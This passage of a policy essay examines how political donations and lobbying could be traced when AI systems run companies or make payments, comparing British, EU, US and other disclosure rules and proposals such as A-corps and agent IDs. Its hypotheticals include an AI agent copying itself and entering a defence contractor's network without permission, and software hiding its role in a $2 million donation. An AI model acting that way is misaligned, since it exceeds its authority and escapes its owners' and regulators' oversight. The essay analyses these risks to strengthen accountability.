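| Tamarack Aspen | A super PAC's late donor report | None yet on the original source |
| Payments to Michael Cohen | Bank reports leaked by an IRS analyst | The companies' own confirmation |
| Insurers' money for the Chamber of Commerce | Reporters with tax records and inside sources | None needed |
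| Manafort's client in Brussels | Press reports in 2016 | Internal emails and a guilty plea |
| Net neutrality comments | Researchers who spotted repeated wording | State subpoenas |
| Entergy's paid actors | Actors who talked to a local news site | A city investigation |
| Southern California gas heater comments | Agency staff who contacted the supposed senders | None yet on who paid |
| Tenet Media | A federal indictment (how the inquiry began is not public) | Records of wire transfers |
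| *The Wire by Acutus* | A lawyer who doubted an emailed reporter | The site's code, but not who paid |
| AI accounts on Change My View | The researchers' own admission | A draft paper |
| Russian front research centre | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI's account of the operation |

None of these cases is known to have begun with the FEC or the IRS checking a filing on its own initiative. Public filings still mattered, because they gave the Campaign Legal Center a company name to look up and a late report to question. In most of the cases where the public learned who had paid, someone talked or an investigator obtained private records.

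Software could have done the work of some of the people who talked, such as writing Manafort's instructions to his lobbyists or answering questions as Tenet's invented investor. It could not easily have replaced Householder, the FTX executives who lent their names, or the actors at the council hearing.

The table can't show how often schemes like these escape notice, because it contains only the ones that somebody found. Those are likely to be the clumsier ones, or the ones with a disgruntled participant or a bankrupt sponsor. If careful operations mostly succeed, they are missing from the table, and their number can't be estimated from the exposed cases. Similarly, nobody has documented a case of AI-controlled money, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because nobody has been looking.

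The IRS has partly addressed this problem by auditing random samples of returns, including ones that looked normal, to estimate how much tax people evade. Nobody does this for the sources of political money. In 1979, Congress took away the FEC's power to audit committees at random. The GAO does check a random sample of lobbying reports each year, but only reports from people who registered.

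## Stronger rules: what other countries require and what has been proposed

Other countries already have several rules that would have changed what voters learned about Tallow Creek, and others have been before Congress for years. A rule could block the company's $2 million gift, or let voters trace it to Ellen Marsh before the election. A rule could also show whether Marsh or her software chose to make the gift, but very few laws or bills are designed to do that.

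### Britain's public register of owners

Since 2016, British companies have had to name their "people with significant control" in a public register. These are mainly people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who can appoint most of the directors. Anyone can search the register online for free. A British company must also have at least one human director, whose name is public. If Tallow Creek were British, a reporter who knew the company's name could find Marsh's name in about a minute.

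But for years nobody checked what companies filed. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the register and found about 4,000 owners under the age of two, including one not yet born. The first person prosecuted for false filing, also in 2018, was Kevin Brewer, a businessman who had formed companies in politicians' names to show how easy it was.

In 2023 Parliament let Companies House, the agency in charge of the register, question and reject filings. Since November 2025 new directors and owners have had to prove their identity, and existing ones were given a year to do the same. These checks would make it much harder for an AI system to invent a British owner. But the register would list Marsh as the owner whether she ran the company herself or had given software the passwords to run it.

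### Britain's bill on political donations

In *Report from the Independent Review into Countering Foreign Financial Influence and Interference*, the cabinet minister Steve Reed (2026) told Parliament that recent cases had exposed weaknesses in British politics, including that of Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament who was sentenced for bribery. Reed had commissioned a review from Philip Rycroft, a retired senior civil servant, and the government has put many of the review's recommendations into the Representation of the People Bill.

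The House of Commons passed the Representation of the People Bill by 411 votes to 102 on 2 September 2026, according to *Is anybody gonna find out?* (Kieran, 2026). The bill is not yet law, and UK Parliament's page on it lists committee sittings in the House of Lords until 16 December.

The bill would set three tests for companies that give to parties or candidates. Under the government's *political finance* guidance, a company must have earned enough revenue to cover the donation, have its headquarters in the UK, and be majority-owned or controlled by UK voters or by UK citizens who usually live in the UK. Under the government's *Flowchart of Donations Rules*, a company fails if another company owns most of it.

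These tests would have stopped Lev Parnas's energy company, which had no income, and would stop Bayern's pair of companies that own each other. They would not stop a British company like Tallow Creek, which sells software and has one human owner, because the person checking the gift would look at the company's accounts and ownership, and neither shows who chose the recipient.

Critics think revenue is too easy a test. Vijay Rangarajan, chief executive of the Electoral Commission, which regulates British political finance, told MPs that profit from the last couple of years' accounts would be a better measure, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Lloyd Hatton contributions to the Representation of the People Bill*. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, an official ethics body, had also recommended limiting companies' donations to two years' profit after tax, according to the campaign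 group Spotlight on Corruption's *New Representation of the People Bill*. The ministry in charge of the bill replied, in MHCLG's *coverage of new political donation rules* (2026), that a profit test would be unfair to genuine businesses going through a difficult period.

The choice of test would matter a great deal for a business run by AI. A British company with the combined results of Andon Labs' 15 businesses, which lost money on sales of $825.91, could donate up to that amount under a revenue test and nothing under a profit test. The critics have the better argument, because a company can take in revenue without having money of its own to give, while a profit suggests that it has some. Under a profit test, the owner of a struggling business could still donate under her own name.

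The bill would also ban gifts of cryptocurrency to parties. Under the clause in Hansard's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), a party must treat any such gift as coming from someone who is not allowed to donate. The ban would apply retroactively to gifts received since 25 March 2026, the day the government announced its plans. Ireland, Brazil and some US states already have bans, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Prohibiting crypto donations to tackle dirty money and foreign interference threats* (2026).

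One of Rycroft's reasons was that AI tools can split cryptocurrency into small amounts, perhaps below the level at which parties must declare a donation. The government quotes this in the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill ECHR Memorandum*, which defends the bill on human rights grounds. Rycroft was worried about people using AI to hide foreign money, but the ban would work equally well against an AI system donating from its own wallet.

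The ban covers only donations made in cryptocurrency, so a donor could sell cryptocurrency and donate the pounds. Picton (2026), in *A bold first step*, asks whether its text does enough to keep cryptocurrency money out of politics. But the donor would normally have to use an exchange and a bank that had checked somebody's identity, and an investigator could question that person.

Another new duty would require parties to assess the risk that a large donation is foreign or illicit before they accept it. Parliament could easily add a question about who approved the gift. A company could lie in its answer, but prosecutors could then use the false statement against it, as they did against Parnas. At present, a company in Tallow Creek's position could hide the software's role without lying.

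Rycroft also wanted the Electoral Commission to be able to demand relevant material from any person or organisation, according to the House of Lords Library. The Commission could then obtain a company's messages and perhaps an AI developer's logs, where the evidence about Marsh and her software would be, but it would still need a reason to ask for them.

### Advertising and lobbying in the European Union

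Since 10 October 2025, political ads in the European Union have had to carry a label naming the sponsor and any entity that ultimately controls it. A linked notice must disclose the amount spent and whether the money came from inside or outside the EU. Sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads in the three months before an election. The rules cover online ads as well as television, so an American group that moved its attack ads to YouTube in October to avoid reporting could not do the same in the EU.

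These rules also contain one of the few existing requirements to disclose a decision by AI. The notice for an online political ad targeted using personal data must show whether an AI system helped choose who saw the ad. It does not have to show whether an AI system chose the candidate, wrote the ad or decided to pay for it. Still, the requirement shows that regulators can include a question about AI in advertising disclosures.

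Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU rather than comply with rules they called unworkable or too uncertain. Their withdrawal took a cheap channel away from hidden sponsors, but also from small parties and charities that had used it openly. It also gives sponsors a reason to pay for posts that aren't labelled as advertising, which the rules can cover but regulators will find harder to detect.

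The EU's lobbying register is formally voluntary, but lobbyists must join it before they can meet European commissioners or get certain other kinds of access. Registered organisations disclose their budgets, clients and interests, and a small secretariat checks some of the entries. The European Court of Auditors found in 2024 that the institutions had to record only planned meetings, so emails and phone calls left no public record. This gap matters for AI systems because software can send any number of emails, while meetings so far still require a person to attend.

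### Registers for foreign influence

Since December 2018, Australia has required people who lobby or campaign for foreign governments and related groups to register. Some early disputes involved people who were not hiding their activities. LibertyWorks, a conservative group in Brisbane, went to court after officials asked about a conference it had organised with the American Conservative Union. The High Court upheld the scheme in 2021. A parliamentary committee that reviewed the scheme in 2024 concluded that it needed substantial reform.

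Canada's Parliament created a register in June 2024, partly in response to reports of Chinese interference in the country's elections, but the register had not opened eighteen months later.

Both schemes cover work for foreign states, parties and organisations connected to them. Neither register would normally apply if an AI system ran a private company and pursued its own aims. FARA is broader, because it also covers work for foreign companies and most individuals abroad.

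### Naming the original donor

In the United States, the main proposal against dark money is the DISCLOSE Act, which Democrats first introduced in 2010. Under recent versions, an organisation that spends more than $10,000 on federal campaigns in an election cycle would have to report within 24 hours and name anyone who gave it $10,000 or more. Sending money to another group for campaign use would count as spending. Companies that have to report would also have to list their beneficial owners.

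If the Act had been law in 2026, Bright Rivers Action would have had to name Tallow Creek the day after it paid the super PAC on 8 September. Voters could have seen the name eight weeks before the election. They might also have seen Marsh's name if the Act had treated the company's own gift as campaign spending.

A nonprofit does not have to name donors in its report if they forbid it to use their money for campaigns. It can also pay for campaigns from a separate account and name only the donors to that account. Charities need exceptions like these, because otherwise a person who gave to a food bank might be named in a report about an election ad. But money given for other work can still free up unrestricted money for politics, which is the problem that Anthropic's $40 million gift to Public First Action raised.

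The Honest Ads Act would extend to paid online ads the rules that cover television ads naming a candidate shortly before an election. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly American visitors would keep a public file on anyone who spent more than $500 a year on political ads. The file would show the ad, the buyer, the price and the intended audience. A sponsor who paid an influencer directly would not appear in the file, because the platform would not have sold anything.

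Petry notes that these measures have passed the House several times. The DISCLOSE Act came closest to passing the Senate in 2010, when it fell one vote short of the 60 needed to end debate. A vote in 2022 split 49 to 49. Neither Act is law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to start again.

Arizona has acted without Congress. In 2022 its voters approved, by 72% to 28%, a law that requires groups spending more than $50,000 on statewide campaigns to trace donations above $5,000 through any intermediaries and name the original source. Opponents have challenged the law in court, but it is evidence that a state can write a workable rule of this kind and that voters support it.

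If the 20 states suing the Treasury got ownership reporting restored, investigators could find Marsh without going through a bank, but the public could not, because the register was always confidential. Neither the register nor the DISCLOSE Act would show what her software had done. Enforcing the DISCLOSE Act would also fall largely to the FEC, which cannot currently open an investigation.

### A wider definition of lobbying

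Reformers have tried for years to remove the rule that exempts people who spend less than 20% of their time for a client on lobbying. A large elections bill that the House passed in 2021 would have cut the figure to 10% and covered people who advise on lobbying without contacting officials themselves. Michael Cohen's corporate clients said they paid him for similar advice. The bill stalled in the Senate.

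Canada's lobbying commissioner has made a bigger change. Since January 2026, a company has had to register when its employees together spend about eight hours lobbying in four weeks, down from about 32 hours. Because employees' time is added together, a company can't avoid registering by dividing the work among more people.

All these tests measure human working time, which AI reduces. An employee who spends an hour a week approving letters written by software would fall below even the Canadian threshold. Lawmakers could count contacts instead, whether a person or software makes them. A company that sent twenty emails to Senate aides about a bill would then register as the client, even if no employee had written one. The filing would reveal the company's lobbying, but not that software had planned it, unless the company also had to disclose that.

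Counting contacts would also cover many people and groups not usually considered lobbyists, such as a small charity that writes to its senators every month. A high threshold would exempt most of them. Organisations that use software to send messages in bulk would still reach it easily, so the burden would fall mainly on them.

### How to tell one AI agent from another

Several legal scholars start from a different problem, identifying which AI system acted. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a woman in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to improve her home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI comes to her door because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can work out which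 one was responsible.

The paper separates two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification links an AI system's action to the person or company it acts for, similar to how banks check who their customers are. "Thick" identification tells the AI agents themselves apart, by finding a stable unit with consistent goals that a court could fine or restrict.

Arbel and colleagues think thin identification will not be enough on its own, because owners cannot watch everything their agents do and may be abroad or have no money. They want the law to give AI agents their own reasons to behave, which requires penalizing the right agent. Their argument assumes only that agents pursue their goals and avoid losing what they need to reach them, not that they are conscious.

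One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI runs. Founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. A new A-corp would receive a secret digital key. Whichever AI system held the key could act for the company and give other agents limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. A bank would check each permission against a public registry in a fraction of a second. If an agent acted without valid credentials, its actions would not legally count as the A-corp's.

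This would leave a signed record of every action, which an investigator could trace to the A-corp and its owners. Web browsers already use similar certificates to check that a website is genuine.

The argument for thick identification is more speculative. Arbel and colleagues expect that the AI systems in charge of an A-corp would share its key only with agents that had the same goals, because every agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals are. An A-corp that shared its key with agents with other goals would waste its money and fail. The survivors would behave like single agents, and the threat of a fine would influence them. This is a prediction about a market that doesn't exist yet, and it relies on badly run A-corps failing before they do much harm.

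### What the A-corp would do to political money

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough people would use A-corps voluntarily, partly because some businesses would rather not know who they are dealing with. A fundraiser offered $2 million seems particularly likely to feel that way. They therefore propose requiring AI agents that take economically significant actions to act through a registered A-corp, and requiring businesses that deal with these agents to check their credentials. A business that failed to check could share liability for any resulting harm.

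Under such a law, Tallow Creek would have to be an A-corp if Marsh had handed control of it to her software. Its bank and Bright Rivers Action would have a record that an AI-run company had sent the money, and the registry would list Marsh as the owner. If she had only taken the software's advice and made the payment herself, Tallow Creek could remain an ordinary company. None of the foreign or American rules above would distinguish between the two cases in this way.

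The credentials would show that software sent the payment, but not whether Marsh told it to. Voters would also learn little, because the super PAC's report would still name only the nonprofit. They would need something like the DISCLOSE Act to see that the original donor was an A-corp. An owner who wanted to hide the software's role could let it use her own bank login, making the payment look like hers. The proposal includes penalties for false credentials, but somebody would first have to discover that an agent was acting without any.

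An A-corp would also give an AI system a lawful base, because it could own property, make contracts and sue, and would outlast any single agent inside it. Arbel and colleagues present this as a safety benefit. An AI system with bad goals would have less reason to break the law if it could "steadily accumulate assets, and spend those assets to further their goals". But it could also lawfully spend those assets on political influence.

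They recognise that a human owner would not want the AI to spend the company's money on its own aims, and might withdraw the profits or close the company. They also suggest that an owner might find it worthwhile to pay the AI a kind of salary by letting it use some of the assets as it liked. If the AI donated its salary to a super PAC, the donation would be legal, and the public record would name the owner, who had agreed not to interfere.

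The paper's reply to fears of an AI oligarchy depends on politics: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." It suggests that governments could tax A-corps, keep them out of critical sectors or limit their size until they have a good record. Those are sensible tools, but A-corps with large political budgets would have strong reason to oppose them, so the defence is much stronger if A-corps have to stay out of elections.

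Arbel and colleagues leave the full list of an A-corp's powers to lawmakers, who could exclude political spending. *Citizens United* would make this difficult, because Justice Kennedy rejected the idea that a state can make companies give up free speech in exchange for the advantages of being a company. An A-corp's owners could argue that its spending was their speech, although they would have trouble explaining how if they had not chosen it. Petry describes a broader attempt in Montana, whose high court allowed a proposal to eliminate corporate political spending to go on the ballot.

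*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes a structure with more human control, in which an AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose and people would control the holding company that owned it. Brensing says a pilot using EU limited companies is under development. A fixed purpose could rule out political spending from the start. The operating company would also fail the proposed British test for donors, because another company would own it. The holding company might pass, but the people who controlled it would have to approve any gift and could answer questions about it.

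### Identifying the agent behind a payment

Lawmakers could require identification without creating a new kind of company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes that each running copy of an AI system could carry an identifier. Anyone dealing with that copy could look up information such as which model it used and whether it had caused problems before. A nonprofit could refuse a large gift from an agent without an identifier. But a system trying to pass as human would leave its identifier out, so the proposal is most useful with agents that don't hide that they are AI.

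Payment firms are better placed to enforce a rule because most large donations go through them. They already have to identify their customers, and a new rule could also require them to record which agent sent a payment and whether a person had approved it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already distinguishes purchases made with the user present from those an agent makes later under standing instructions. If a bank kept the same information for political payments, its records would show whether Marsh was present when Tallow Creek paid Bright Rivers Action.

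This would create some evidence where there is now almost none. But Marsh could click "approve" on everything without reading it, and the bank would record a human decision. An investigator would have to look at how long she took and whether she ever refused. The duty would also do little about cryptocurrency payments from a private wallet, since no firm would be able to ask.

### Developers' own rules

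AI companies can restrict political use without waiting for a law. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban using its services for political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic had a similarly broad ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target individual voters. Anthropic said the old policy also prevented legitimate policy research and political writing.

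OpenAI's rule would cover more of these routes, at least on paper. An agent that wrote to Senate aides for a client would break it even if it disclosed whom it worked for. But congressional staff and outside groups have reportedly used ChatGPT to help draft legislation, so the line between lobbying and ordinary office work must be hard to enforce. A narrower rule is easier to defend and probably easier to enforce, but it permits Marsh's request for advice on House races.

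Neither company's policy applies to models that people download and run themselves. A developer can also change its policy at any time, as Anthropic did, and voters can't check how often it enforces it. Requiring developers to publish the number of political accounts they ban each year would at least give outsiders figures to compare.

### Donors' privacy and safety

Any rule that names more donors will expose some people who have good reasons to stay private. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership lists of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the civil rights organisation. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and been threatened with violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the state could not have the lists, because people who fear reprisals may stop joining groups.

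The Court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors. The lists were supposed to be confidential, but the state had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. It had also rarely used them to start investigations. By six votes to three, the Court struck down the requirement for all charities, including those whose donors faced no threat. It said a disclosure rule must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

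Civil liberties advocates, as well as wealthy conservatives, have raised this objection. In 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union opposed the House's elections bill, partly because it thought the bill's DISCLOSE provisions would reveal who donated to groups that merely discussed public issues. In a similar dispute in Europe, the EU's highest court struck down a rule in 2022 that opened registers of company owners to everyone, because it found that the rule intruded too far on private life.

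Reformers reply that elections are different from charity regulation. Voters have an interest in knowing who is trying to influence them, and eight justices accepted that interest in *Citizens United*. High disclosure thresholds also keep ordinary members anonymous. The DISCLOSE Act, for example, would not have named an NAACP member who paid modest annual dues. Recent versions of the act exempt donors who would face serious threats, and Arizona's law exempts people at risk of physical harm.

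This reply is good for a donor who gives $2 million to affect a House race, but less convincing for one who gives $10,000 to an advocacy group and disagrees with one of its ads. An exemption for threatened donors also works best for people who already know they are in danger and can prove it.

The privacy argument is much weaker for AI systems themselves, because software has no job or family that someone could threaten to keep it quiet. The risk from making it identify itself falls on the people who use it. For example, a woman hiding from a violent partner might want an agent to shop for her without revealing her name. Arbel and colleagues compare their credentials to a credit card, which shows a shop that the payment is good while the bank keeps the customer's details. Such credentials would keep her name from the shop. But they also propose listing the owners of A-corps on a public register,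 so lawmakers adopting their proposal would have to decide who could see the names.

### Burdens and new routes around the rules

Complicated rules are harder to follow for a local party branch, which may depend on a volunteer treasurer, than for a large company that can hire lawyers. *Loose ends* (Picton and Hawley, 2026) reports that the British government has proposed almost 300 amendments to its own elections bill, including a five-page amendment on donations from voters abroad. Rangarajan told MPs that the time available to train parties and volunteers was "tight", although he also wanted several of the political finance rules to be stronger.

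The bill's defenders can point out that its strictest limits affect few people. The bill would cap donations from British voters living abroad at £100,000 a year. An average of about 57 donors a year, including those living in Britain, gave more than that between 2015 and 2025, according to the government's human rights memorandum. Some opponents still think the bill is aimed at them. Kieran quotes Danny Kruger, an MP for the right-wing party Reform UK, who called it "a flagrantly partisan attempt to kneecap Reform UK".

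The displacement objection is that people who want to hide will move to whatever route is still open. Lobbying provides some evidence for this. After Congress tightened the rules in 2007, the number of registered lobbyists in Washington fell from nearly 15,000 to about 12,000 within six years, while many people who left the register kept working as advisers. Other things changed too, including how many bills Congress passed, so the new rules probably explain only part of the fall.

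AI could make displacement faster. An agent can compare every state's rules in an afternoon and recommend the state with the least demanding ones, much as companies now choose where to register. If Congress required disclosure of the donors behind super PACs but not of those paying influencers, more money would probably go to influencers.

Reformers answer that some routes make hiding harder than others. A donor who can no longer send cryptocurrency to a British party has to use a bank, which will ask for a name and address. A company that can no longer lobby by email without registering may have to hire someone to lobby in person. In both cases, an AI system trying to stay hidden would have to rely on another person, who could later reveal what they know.
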